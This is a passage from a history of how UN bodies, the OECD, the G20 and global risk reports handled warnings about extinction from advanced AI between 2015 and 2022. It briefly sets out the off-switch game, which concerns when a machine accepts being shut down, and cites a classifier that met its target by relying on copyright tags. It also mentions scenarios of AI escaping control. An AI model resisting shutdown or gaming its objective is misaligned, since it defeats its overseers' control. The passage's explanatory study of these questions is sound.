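Some other speakers in Geneva knew the arguments about extinction but talked about different subjects. Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, spoke in the plenary on poverty, where, according to ITU's report, he explained how text-to-speech software could help people who cannot read. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google had both been on the scientific organising committee of the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017*, the January conference in California that produced the Asilomar principles.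 In Geneva, Norvig repeated a colleague's joke that AI is like the raisins in raisin bread, which is mostly bread, and added that the answer to a problem is sometimes a truck or a shovel. Horvitz described predicting cholera outbreaks.

The meeting was a poor setting for pressing concerns about superintelligence. According to the transcript of ITU's poverty plenary, the moderator, Anja Kaspersen of the Red Cross, said that some of the issues discussed over the previous two days might seem a little like science fiction, whereas deprivation was happening now. She mentioned that morning's news of cholera in Yemen. At the closing session, Russell said he had focused on the risks because he was sure everyone else would talk about the opportunities (ITU (2017)). He then named cheap one-to-one tutoring as the area where AI could do the most good.

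ITU's head, Houlin Zhao, told the summit's opening session that António Guterres, the new Secretary-General, had phoned him in February to ask for briefings on AI. According to ITU's transcript, Guterres had also proposed a special advisory committee on AI but wanted to wait until after the summit. Guterres did not appoint one until October 2023.

### Cambridge and the word "trust"

People who worried about extinction led two of the four tracks at the second summit, in May 2018. Russell led the track on satellite images (ITU, 2018). A team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the neighbouring Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence led the track on "Trust in AI". The other two were on health and smart cities.

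According to CSER's *UN Conference* (2018), the Cambridge team divided trust into three parts: developers must earn the trust of the communities they serve, developers must be able to trust each other across borders and companies, and AI systems must be "demonstrably trustworthy". The team presented three projects for each part and launched an incubator called the TrustFactory.

This translation was sensible, because developers who trust each other have less reason to race, and a demonstrably trustworthy system would solve much of the control problem. But people who did not already know these arguments would have heard something milder. Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018) reports that Jess Whittlestone, one of the team, argued that AI policy has to anticipate problems more than other technology policy does, without falling for hype. Digital Watch's *Ideas for impact*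 lists the broader outcomes at the final presentations, which were that the idea of trust needed more thought and that cultural differences and diversity mattered.

The word "trust" also suited companies that wanted customers. One participant complained in a blog post, *Rough notes from the AI for Global Good Summit* (2018), that much of the discussion was about how to get people to "trust these systems that we're building for their own good". For such companies, distrust is an obstacle to sales, whereas in Bostrom's argument it is the correct response to a system nobody has learned to control.

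The summit had a panel called "Safe and Secure AI". The transcript, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), shows that the speakers meant different things by "safe". The moderator, the engineer Thomas Wiegand, wanted systems that work as intended, reflect a consensus that they should exist, and resist hackers. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation unit, talked about tools for helping refugees and about privacy. A speaker from the accountancy firm PwC, a sponsor of the summit, said its auditors had a "huge opportunity" to audit AI.

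The most useful contribution came from the machine learning researcher Wojciech Samek, whose group had studied a system that won an international image recognition competition. The system was good at identifying horses, but when the group mapped which parts of a picture influenced its decisions, they found that it often relied on a copyright tag in the corner. Many of the horse pictures in the training data came from the same websites and had the same tag. Researchers had reported the system's error rate for years without noticing. Samek was arguing for AI that people can inspect, but his example also illustrates Russell's point on a small scale, because the system met the target its builders had set without learning what they wanted. A few minutes later another speaker dismissed the idea of a "terminator scenario" because there are mathematical limits to what computers can do. Such limits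 exist, but that does not show they are low enough to be reassuring.

In an interview at the 2018 summit, Russell said that AI systems had a long way to go before they posed a real threat, but that "you can't have the benefits unless you address the risks" (AI for Good's *How the responsible use of AI will determine its impact*). Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, and if they specify it wrongly, they lose control of what the machine does. In a keynote for the 2020 online summit, Russell proposed instead building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask (AI for Good's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*).

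A simplified example based on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, shows why this might work. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner stops the plan in the bad case, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does better by its own measure if it lets the owner switch it off. If it is already certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by asking, so the safety comes from its uncertainty. The result also depends on the owner being able to recognise a bad plan.

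Russell spoke at three AI for Good events in four years, more often than Bostrom spoke at the UN. But the summits were meant to produce projects for the SDGs. The clearest result of 2018 was a joint ITU and World Health Organization group, chaired by Wiegand, on how to test medical AI.

### The compendium of UN projects

Since 2018 ITU has compiled a yearly list of what UN bodies are doing with AI.

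| Edition | UN bodies taking part | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36 | More than 260 |
| 2021 | 40 | 228 |
| 2022 | 40 | 281, of which 84 were new |
| 2023 | 47 | 408 |
| 2024 | 53 | 729 |

The 2020 figures come from the UN Innovation Network's *United Nations Activities on AI*, the 2021 and 2022 figures from ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2021* (2021) and *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022* (2023), and the 2023 figure from ITU. UN DESA's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024* gives the last figure. The figures are a rough guide, because a "project" can be anything from a conference to a piece of software, and ITU reprints old entries for bodies that send nothing new.

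Most of the work is practical. In 2021, health, industry and reducing inequality were among the projects' most common goals, and more than 15 per cent of the projects dealt with COVID-19 or pandemic preparedness. In his 2018 talk, Kirkpatrick described software that monitors local radio in Uganda for mentions of disease or floods, and a program that predicts which septic tanks drivers will fail to empty in a refugee camp in Jordan. The UN Development Programme used AI to compare national budgets with the SDGs, which, according to IISD, cut weeks of work to hours.

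ITU also used the compendium to look for gaps, to help the UN decide what to do next. It compared the projects with the seventeen SDGs and found too few on clean water, energy, oceans and life on land. This method is reasonable for a development system, but it can only find gaps in work on the goals. The SDGs, which governments adopted in 2015, do not mention advanced AI, so the comparison could not identify the absence of work on controlling it.

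### The chief executives' strategy

In 2019 the heads of the UN's agencies, who meet as the Chief Executives Board under the Secretary-General, endorsed a system-wide AI strategy drafted under ITU's lead. The strategy, whose title includes the phrase "supporting capacity development", aimed to help countries acquire the means to use AI themselves, with special attention to the poorest billion people. Its road map covered internet access, data, skills, and governments' ability to make AI policy and law.

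The strategy made the development framing part of the UN's institutional work. In 2020 the UN Chief Executives Board and its programme committee set up a working group on AI, led jointly by ITU and UNESCO, to support the capacity strategy and the work on ethics. The same committee coordinated the UN agencies' comments on UNESCO's draft recommendation in the summer of 2020, shortly before "long-term AI" disappeared from the text. The board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* lists the twelve bodies that drafted the comments. These bodies dealt with labour, migration, children, food, human rights, crime and similar subjects, and none had a reason of its own to defend research on long-term AI.

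### The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, as chairs. Amandeep Singh Gill, who was chairing the weapons talks, co-directed its secretariat. The panel covered digital technology in general, from mobile money to cybersecurity, and invited outside contributions.

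Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford who worked on catastrophic risk sent a submission to the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (2019), by Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, suggested that the UN could set up a body to coordinate international law on AI, an intergovernmental panel to assess the technology as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and a research organisation to build AI in the public interest, including for the Sustainable Development Goals. Bostrom had not made such specific requests in 2015. The proposals also used the UN's own vocabulary, so the High-level Panel did not have to believe in superintelligence to accept them.

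*The Age of Digital Interdependence*, which the panel published in June 2019, did not address any of the three. In recommendation 3C, on AI, the panel called for people to be able to explain the decisions of "autonomous intelligent systems" and to be accountable for their use. It also called for audits and certification to check that the systems meet engineering and ethical standards. The panel added that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines", a statement that governments in Geneva had been unable to agree on.

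Recommendation 3C has some value for long-term safety. The panel suggested audits against engineering standards, which many people now propose for the most capable models, four years before governments took the idea seriously. But the panel placed the recommendation in a chapter on human rights and human agency, and its examples of standards were transparency and the absence of bias. An auditor following it would have checked whether a system was fair and explainable, but would have had no instruction to test what it might do if people tried to stop it.

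The Secretary-General's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* followed in June 2020. Guterres counted more than 160 sets of AI principles and named three problems with them: developing countries had little part in the discussions, nobody coordinated them, and governments lacked expertise. He proposed an advisory body on global cooperation on AI, the idea Zhao had described in 2017.

In the follow-up to the panel's report, the UN asked governments and organisations to "champion" each recommendation. For recommendation 3C, it chose France, Finland and the Future of Life Institute. The UN therefore included people who worried about extinction, but the recommendation they agreed to promote was about explainability and accountability. The Secretary-General's next large report, *Our Common Agenda*, came out in 2021.

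### The G7, the OECD and the G20

Outside the UN, smaller groups of governments were also writing AI principles. G7 leaders adopted the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* at their June 2018 summit in Canada. Most of its twelve commitments concern growth, jobs, skills, women's participation and the free flow of data. Safety appears in a list of issues for research and investment, alongside security and gender bias.

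The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, produced the most influential text. An expert group of more than fifty people drafted it over the winter of 2018–19. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's members adopted it as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, and six other countries joined them, making 42 in all. Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

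The G20 copied the five principles in June 2019. Its ministers attached them to a statement, and the leaders welcomed them as "non-binding" at the Osaka summit later that month. This extended the principles to China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which were not OECD members, and moved them to the "agreed" stage of the four-stage scale in about five weeks. Weapons diplomats from many of the same governments took five years to agree on their eleven guiding principles.

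### The OECD's safety clause and the Asilomar principles

Researchers at the Future of Life Institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had agreed on the 23 Asilomar principles. The institute kept only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. The OECD's experts could therefore have consulted a short, well-known text that covered the same subjects and went further. The table compares the OECD's principle 1.4 on robustness, security and safety, as adopted in 2019, with the Asilomar principles on the same points.

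| Point | OECD clause 1.4 | Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" | Safe "throughout their operational lifetime" (6) |
| Standard | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Safe "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" (6) |
| Conditions | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, "or other adverse conditions" | No limit stated (6) |
| After a failure | Traceable data, processes and decisions | People can find out why the system caused harm (7) |
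| Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | All risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks" (21) |
| Effort | Systematic risk management at every phase | In proportion to expected impact (21) |
| The system's goals | None | Highly autonomous systems need goals that align with human values (10) |
| Future abilities | None | No strong assumptions about upper limits (19) |
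| Self-improvement | None | Strict safety and control measures (22) |
| Superintelligence | None | Only for the benefit of all humanity (23) |

The two texts are close on the first four points. The OECD's is more practical because a company can keep records of its data and an inspector can ask to see them. The texts differ on which risks matter and on anything to do with a machine's goals.

The limit to foreseeable use sounds like the language of product safety, where a manufacturer has to guard against the ways customers can be expected to use or misuse a product. A government could still apply the clause to the catastrophe that Bostrom feared, because "other adverse conditions" is a broad phrase and his catastrophe would happen in normal use, with the owner asking for paperclips and the machine making them. But the clause focuses on the user and the surroundings, so a developer could satisfy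 it in good faith without ever examining the system's goals.

The OECD's definition of AI also assumed that people set a system's objectives. In 2019 it defined an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This covers a person giving a machine the wrong objective, as in Russell's King Midas example, but not a system that learns a goal nobody gave it, as Samek's classifier learned to rely on copyright tags. In November 2023 the OECD removed "human-defined" and referred instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". In May 2024 it added to clause 1.4 of its AI principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways.

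The idea that people might need to stop an AI system predates the OECD's 2019 principles. In 2017, a group convened by Japan's communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI research, intended for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. They include a principle of "controllability", with advice to test systems in a closed environment first and to check that people can shut them down or disconnect them from networks. Japan was an OECD member and its proposal was mild, so the idea was hardly too exotic for the negotiators in 2019. They may have thought that "robust, secure and safe" already covered it.

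Politicians could also accept the stronger language. In August 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting all 23 Asilomar principles, including those on existential risk and superintelligence. The resolution was symbolic, and California did not have to negotiate with Russia or China, but the G20's principles were not binding either. Governments therefore probably would not have objected to the wording itself. The OECD aimed to encourage trade and investment in AI that people would trust, and warnings about the end of humanity did not help with that.

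### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, an idea that French president Emmanuel Macron had already compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It resembled the assessment panel that Kemp and colleagues proposed two months later. An IPCC for AI would have been the natural body to estimate, every year or every five years, how far away human-level machines were. UN officials in this period mostly took such estimates from the expert they had heard most recently.

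The United States was reluctant to join the panel, arguing that it would duplicate the OECD's work and might restrain innovation. It joined in the spring of 2020, when it wanted democracies to work together against China's influence over the technology. By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, which started on 15 June 2020 with fourteen countries and the European Union as members and a secretariat at the OECD.

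The partnership had four working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Bengio co-chaired the responsible AI group. The groups ran projects, but none was responsible for assessing AI as a whole. Until after 2022, AI researchers had no equivalent of the intergovernmental panel on climate change, which was set up before most governments believed in the danger and whose reports helped to change their minds.

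### Why the development framing spread

UN agencies could adopt AI for development work without seeking outside approval. The World Food Programme already had a mandate and a budget to deliver food, and it could use AI to read satellite images of camps and crops. Robert Opp, its head of innovation, told the 2017 summit that 800 million people did not have enough to eat and that the world would not end hunger by 2030 at the current rate. An agency that found AI useful could show its donors the result within a year or two, which no agency could do for work on the control problem.

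Poorer countries also wanted AI. Their delegates had little reason to discuss restraining a technology they did not yet have, and to them it was obviously unjust that others had it first. Kirkpatrick said in 2017 that AI was unaffordable "for all but the wealthiest". Moustapha Cissé, a researcher at Facebook, pointed out that the American debate about self-driving trucks concerned 3.5 million drivers, 96 per cent of them men, while detecting whitefly on crops such as cassava could improve the lives of about 30 million Ugandans.

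There was also a serious moral argument for putting development first. Kirkpatrick distinguished between the misuse of data and its "missed use", the harm people suffer because nobody used information that could have helped them. If AI can save lives now, people die when it is delayed, and a speaker who asks for caution has to explain which people those would be. The opposing argument relied on Asilomar's principle that effort should be in proportion to expected impact, under which even a small chance of extinction outweighs a great deal of ordinary good. Delegates who doubted that the chance was real had no reason to accept this. The two sides did not have to choose between development and research on control, which would have cost a tiny fraction of the development budget and stopped no project in Uganda, but nobody presented the question to the summits that way.

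### Promotion and participation

Critics of AI for Good regarded it as promotion for the industry and for ITU, and there is plenty of evidence for this. ITU reported that coverage of the 2017 summit had reached over 100 million people and that its tone was "overwhelmingly positive". Companies sponsored the event and spoke at it, and some did both. The first two summits each featured Sophia or another humanoid from Hanson Robotics. The blogger who objected to the talk about trust also thought the Sophia demonstration undermined the physicist Roger Penrose's opening talk at the 2018 summit, which had distinguished computation from intelligence. Because the summit was named for the good that AI could do, it was poorly placed to conclude that some kind of AI should not exist.

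The best defence of AI for Good is that it brought in countries that other forums left out. By 2022 the platform had 40 UN partners and an online community of 81,000 people from more than 180 countries, while the OECD's principles began with 42 governments and the Global Partnership on AI with 15 members. Worldwide rules on advanced AI will need the consent of countries that first encountered AI through a project on crops or tuberculosis, and it is easier to raise a new concern about AI with officials who already have some experience of it.

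This reply is right about attendance but overstates influence. AI for Good did not negotiate any texts, and watching a session online does not give a person a say in one. The governments that wrote the OECD's principles and joined the Global Partnership were mostly those with AI industries of their own. UNESCO was the only one of these bodies where nearly every country had a vote on the wording.

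## Global risk reports and the Secretary-General's agenda

Global risk reports list the worst things that could happen to the world, so they had a place for human extinction that the weapons talks, the crime institute, the ethics drafters and the development agencies lacked. Several organisations produced such reports for governments between 2014 and 2022, and in 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, adopted "existential risk" as a category. Warnings about advanced AI should therefore have received more attention in these reports and on his agenda than anywhere else.

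### Twelve risks with an "infinite" impact

The most ambitious list was the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015). The foundation, a Swedish non-profit, thinks the world cannot solve its largest problems without an international body with the power to make decisions. Its project manager, Dennis Pamlin, wrote the report with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

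Pamlin and Armstrong began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end human life. Robert Oppenheimer had colleagues check this, and they concluded that Teller was wrong but recommended further work on the subject. Pamlin and Armstrong considered the colleagues' report the first on a risk whose worst outcome is for practical purposes infinite. By "infinite impact" they meant the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, so their category is close to existential risk.

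They searched the academic literature for dangers that might have such an impact and compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations. They left out risks that are too small (tsunamis), that nobody can do anything about (nearby gamma-ray bursts) or that other entries already cover (population growth). In January 2014 they tested the list at two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. The participants removed nothing and added the collapse of the global economic and political system.

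The final list included AI as an "emerging" risk, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences. Pamlin and Armstrong used a compressed version of Bostrom's argument to conclude that AI was unique among the twelve risks, because "extinction is more likely than lesser impacts". They also thought an AI that powerful could help counter most of the other risks.

Pamlin and Armstrong then collected probabilities, putting the chance of an infinite impact over a hundred years at 0.005 per cent for nuclear war, 0.00013 per cent for a large asteroid and 0 to 10 per cent for AI. The top of the AI range is 2,000 times the figure for nuclear war and the bottom is zero, so officials could have cited it either to dismiss the risk or to raise alarm about it. Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholders and hoped that better methods would replace them.

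Describing the impact of some risks as "infinite" made it impossible to rank those risks with the usual formula, probability multiplied by impact. If the impact is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so an asteroid and a superintelligence get the same result. Pamlin and Armstrong showed, as they intended, that ordinary tools break down for such risks, but they offered no alternative that a government could use to decide what to fund first.

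The report's ten recommendations were general, and none was specific to AI. They included networks of leaders, better risk assessment, early warning systems, an indicator of global risk and opportunity, and a study of whether to set up a Global Risk Organisation. The report also stated that neither the makers of an extremely intelligent machine nor "some international regulatory regime" could easily control it.

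Journalists were more interested in AI. The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015) put it in the headline, ahead of nuclear war. The Global Challenges Foundation kept AI in its later reports, but near the end. In its *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018), AI comes after solar geoengineering and just before "unknown risks", and in its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020), AI is the last chapter.

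### The World Economic Forum's survey

Far more ministers and executives saw the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, which comes out each January before the Forum's meeting at Davos. The Forum asks several hundred people from its networks in business, government, universities and non-profits to rate a fixed list of risks. For most of this period, they scored each risk for likelihood and impact.

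AI entered the list gradually. In 2014 the technological risks were cyberattacks, data theft and the breakdown of information networks. In 2015 the Forum added the misuse of technologies, with AI as one example alongside 3D printing, geoengineering and synthetic biology. From 2016 the entry covered the harmful consequences of technological advances, intended or not, which in principle includes Bostrom's scenario. The entry never reached the top five for likelihood or impact.

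The 2017 edition gave AI more prominence. Respondents to the Forum's survey ranked AI and robotics first among twelve emerging technologies for potential benefits, potential harm and need for better governance. The report added that some new technologies had almost no regulation because they did not fit the remit of any existing body. That fairly describes what happened to the extinction framing at the UN. In the 2022 edition, most respondents said that international work to reduce the risks of AI had not started or was at an early stage.

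So the same kind of people thought that AI needed governing more than any other technology, yet left it out of the top risks every year. The Forum's method explains much of this. The Forum defined a global risk as something that could seriously harm several countries or industries within ten years, while the experts Bostrom cited expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. It also grouped AI with other technologies in one entry, so a respondent worried about AI but not 3D printing had to average the two.

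The survey was also not a good guide to dangers that people had not recently experienced. In the January 2020 report, respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency two weeks after the report came out.

### A report for diplomats, and its launch

The Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, funded by Finland's foreign ministry, was the only one of these lists written specifically for diplomats. The project collected more than 100 proposals at three workshops, held in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki, and narrowed them to three with the help of over 50 researchers and officials.

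The report used a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction deserves separate treatment. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the second would also prevent all later generations, perhaps a billion years of them. The report noted that people can reasonably reject this argument, and that it assumes the surviving 1 per cent would rebuild.

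They also described an experiment that shows why such reasoning rarely persuades people. Researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. An official who responds to numbers this way will treat human extinction much like any other large disaster.

The short section on AI cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and superintelligence a 75 per cent chance within thirty years after that. Taken at face value, these figures imply at least a 37.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.75) that superintelligence exists by 2070. The section warns that the sample was small and that such subjective opinions are unreliable, but concludes that policymakers should take the possibility seriously. It suggests that AI could upset the political balance or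 help people build other dangerous technologies. AI could also do grave harm by accident if it arrived before researchers had solved the technical problems of making it safe.

The report recommended rules for geoengineering research, international exercises that rehearse an engineered pandemic, and more international attention to existential risk in general. None of the three recommendations was specifically about AI. The report judged each proposal partly by how easy it would be to make progress, which worked against AI. Governments had a health organisation that could run a pandemic exercise, but the report noted that few existing instruments could be applied to superintelligence.

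The University of Oxford's announcement of the report, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017), omitted AI. Published on 3 February for the launch at the Finnish embassy in London, it named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing existential risks, and quoted the report's lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, on disease, climate change and nuclear winter. It did introduce Bostrom, who had briefed UN delegates on superintelligence sixteen months earlier.

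No government had objected at that point. The researchers most worried about AI chose subjects their audience already accepted. The choice is easy to defend, because the announcement was about what governments should do and the report recommended no government action on AI. But diplomats who went to hear about existential risk from the world's leading centre on the subject could have left without learning that its staff worried about AI.

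### How Guterres spoke about AI before the pandemic

By then Guterres had begun to speak about AI, in quite different terms. In his first speech to the General Assembly's annual debate, in September 2017, he listed "the dark side of innovation" among seven threats to the world. He said AI could transform lives but might also dramatically affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2018, he called for a ban on machines that can take human lives at their own discretion. In January 2020 he compared four dangers to the horsemen of the Apocalypse. One was the dark side of technology, and his example of dangerous AI was again autonomous weapons.

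Guterres did use the word "existential", but for climate change, which he called "quite simply, an existential threat for most life on the planet" in May 2018. UN diplomats had long used the word this way, particularly those from low-lying island states, which might cease to exist.

The Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies followed in September 2018. It was a plan for the UN's own staff to support the use of new technologies for the Sustainable Development Goals and to keep them in line with the UN Charter and human rights. One of its five principles was to build on the UN's existing capabilities and mandates. This was prudent because governments guard mandates closely, but it left out the framing of AI as an extinction risk, which no existing mandate covered.

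### COVID-19 and *The Precipice*

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Bostrom's institute, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, in March 2020, as much of the world went into lockdown. He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century and gave a separate estimate for each main cause.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
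| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

Fodor (2020) observes in *Critical review of The Precipice* that AI accounts for roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points by these figures, which also make it fifty times as dangerous as nuclear war and climate change combined. Ord presented the numbers as rough judgements. Fodor disputes the claim they are meant to support, that the present century is uniquely dangerous.

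The pandemic gave Ord a familiar example for his general argument. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) quotes his view that people learn mostly by trial and error, which works only while they can "still feel the sting of the last error". After that, politicians find it hard to keep paying for defences, even against disasters that experts have predicted. According to Lacey's *Risky Business*, Ord spoke of a "newfound willingness to act" at a seminar of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and suggested that the world start by spending 1 per cent of its income on the problem.

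COVID-19 made catastrophic risk a respectable subject, but governments that had just failed to prepare for one pandemic naturally wanted to prepare for the next, and for other sudden crises that cross borders and overwhelm hospitals or supply chains. Unaligned AI, the largest risk in Ord's estimates, resembles a pandemic only in that experts had warned of it.

Some of Ord's contact with the UN in this period is documented. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) included his six-page essay, *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020), in its annual Human Development Report, and its staff thanked him for contributions to that edition and the next. The Future of Humanity Institute published his comment that the UN already did a lot about individual risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less about existential risk as a whole. His biographical page on Edge lists the WHO, the World Bank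 and the World Economic Forum among the bodies he has advised, but not the Secretary-General's office.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020* (2020) is about the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age in which people have become the main force changing the planet. In the foreword, UNDP's head, Achim Steiner, called it an age "in which the dominant risk to our survival is ourselves". That statement fits Ord's view, but Steiner went on to discuss carbon emissions, inequality and the loss of species. The text box accompanying Ord's essay is titled "Existential risk as sustainability". UNDP thus welcomed existential risk as a category by treating it as part of its existing work. The report carries the usual notice that it does not represent the official position of UNDP or of the governments on UNDP's board.

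### *Our Common Agenda*

In September 2020, on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He responded a year later with *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), after an online survey of over 1.5 million people, about 500 written submissions and a series of conversations with governments and invited thinkers. People who worked on existential risk were surprised by how much of their vocabulary the report used.

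Guterres wrote that some global risks are "even existential" and that since the start of the nuclear age humanity has had "the power to bring about its own extinction". He said the likelihood of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" was present on several connected fronts, and named technological advances, climate change and diseases that spread from animals. He wanted a better definition of these risks but thought governments should act without waiting for one, citing the precautionary principle in environmental law.

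In 2017 the Global Priorities Project, based in Oxford, had used nearly the same phrase, writing that nuclear weapons gave humanity "the practical capacity to bring about its own extinction". It had also suggested declarations, reports and political representation for future generations, and Guterres proposed all three. These similarities make some influence likely but don't show whose it was. The idea about nuclear weapons has been common since the 1950s, and Guterres had other sources for the proposals, including the UN Charter's promise to protect "succeeding generations" from war.

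Guterres discussed AI in the same report, in other places.

| Paragraph | Subject of the passage | What Guterres wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 89(a) | Peace and disarmament | A call for "internationally agreed limits on lethal autonomous weapons systems" |
| 93 | The internet and digital technology | A proposal for regulation so that AI is "aligned with shared global values" |
| 97 | Major risks | Technological advances among the sources of possible existential risk, with no technology named |
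| 99 | Crises that might come next | "Technological or scientific developments gone awry", without effective rules to constrain them |

Paragraphs 93 and 97 are within two pages of each other, separated by three paragraphs on international law, but nothing connects AI with extinction. The closest link is the phrase in paragraph 99, which would cover a machine that escapes control. That phrase is the last item in a list, after pandemics, wars, biological attacks, cyberattacks, nuclear events and environmental disasters.

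Paragraph 93 uses the word "aligned", and AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of giving a machine the goals its makers intend. Someone in the Secretary-General's office may have known this, but the surrounding sentences are about internet access, personal data, discrimination and misleading content, so few readers would have taken the word as a reference to that problem.

Following the passage on risk, Guterres proposed that the UN present a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report to governments every five years. He also proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of arrangements to bring together governments, UN bodies, banks, companies and experts in a crisis. The platform would have no permanent staff or building. It would start automatically when a crisis was large enough, whatever its cause, and stop when the crisis was over.

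Neither the report nor the platform suited the risk Ord ranked highest. A five-year cycle is slow for AI. An edition in 2021 would have come out a year before ChatGPT's release, and the next would have been due in 2026. The platform was for responding to crises, and in Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario leaders would not have time to meet. But the platform did not depend on anyone predicting the right crisis, so governments that refused to discuss superintelligence in advance could still have used it if AI systems had begun to cause serious damage more gradually. Many researchers now consider gradual damage at least as likely as a sudden takeover.

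On the four-stage scale, existential risk was now "written" at the highest level of the UN secretariat, but AI as an existential risk was not, except to readers who already knew what "developments gone awry" might refer to.

### Human development and disasters in 2022

UNDP returned to the theme a year later in *A new uncertainty complex* (2022), the first chapter of its next Human Development Report. The chapter traced people's growing sense of insecurity to three new sources: dangerous changes to the planet, the effort to move away from industrial economies, and political polarisation. It also mentioned the renewed fear of nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and cited a study of more than 14 million books, which found that language typical of depression and anxiety had become more common than during either world war.

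AI was a secondary part of this picture. In the foreword to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2021/2022* (2022), Steiner described extremism and demagoguery as "supercharged by social media, artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies". One chart in the report shows much more scope for AI to help workers than to replace them. Both passages again frame AI as a matter of ethics and development.

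The same edition contains a second essay by Ord, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord, 2022). The blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* includes a passage, apparently from this essay, that recommends an institution where the best available forecasters would assign well-tested probabilities to future dangers so that governments could avoid them. This proposal went further than Guterres's five-yearly report. UNDP cannot create such an institution, and no government had to respond to this essay or Ord's first.

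The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction had a stronger basis for taking up the subject. The Sendai Framework, which states agreed in 2015, covers disasters of every size caused by natural, man-made and technological hazards. An official might have stretched the last category to include a machine beyond human control, although governments surely had chemical plants and dams in mind.

In its *Global Assessment Report* of April 2022, the office predicted about 560 disasters a year by 2030, compared with 350 to 500 a year over the previous two decades. It described humanity as in a "spiral of self-destruction", and blamed optimism, the underestimation of danger and a feeling of invincibility. People worried about AI see others in much the same way, but the office was writing mainly about droughts, floods, epidemics and the investments that make them worse. It published a study of existential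 risk and rapid technological change the following year.

### The case against the category

Some scholars would rather the UN had not adopted the language of existential risk, including Luke Kemp, who had helped write the 2019 proposal for three UN bodies on AI. *Democratising Risk*, which he published with Carla Zoe Cremer in December 2021, argues that the best-known work on existential risk rests on the values of a small group, who hope technology will transform humanity and who give weight to the welfare of enormous numbers of possible future people. Those values are part of the definition, because saying that a disaster would destroy humanity's "potential" requires a view about what humanity ought to become, and most of the world's people have never been asked for theirs.

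Their second worry was about power, because almost any measure can seem proportionate when the stakes are nearly unlimited. For example, in a 2019 paper on technologies that might let a few people destroy civilisation, Bostrom had considered very extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance as ways to prevent this. Pamlin and Armstrong's idea of "infinite" impact can lead to the same conclusion, and their foundation openly wants an international body that can make decisions. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency has passed.

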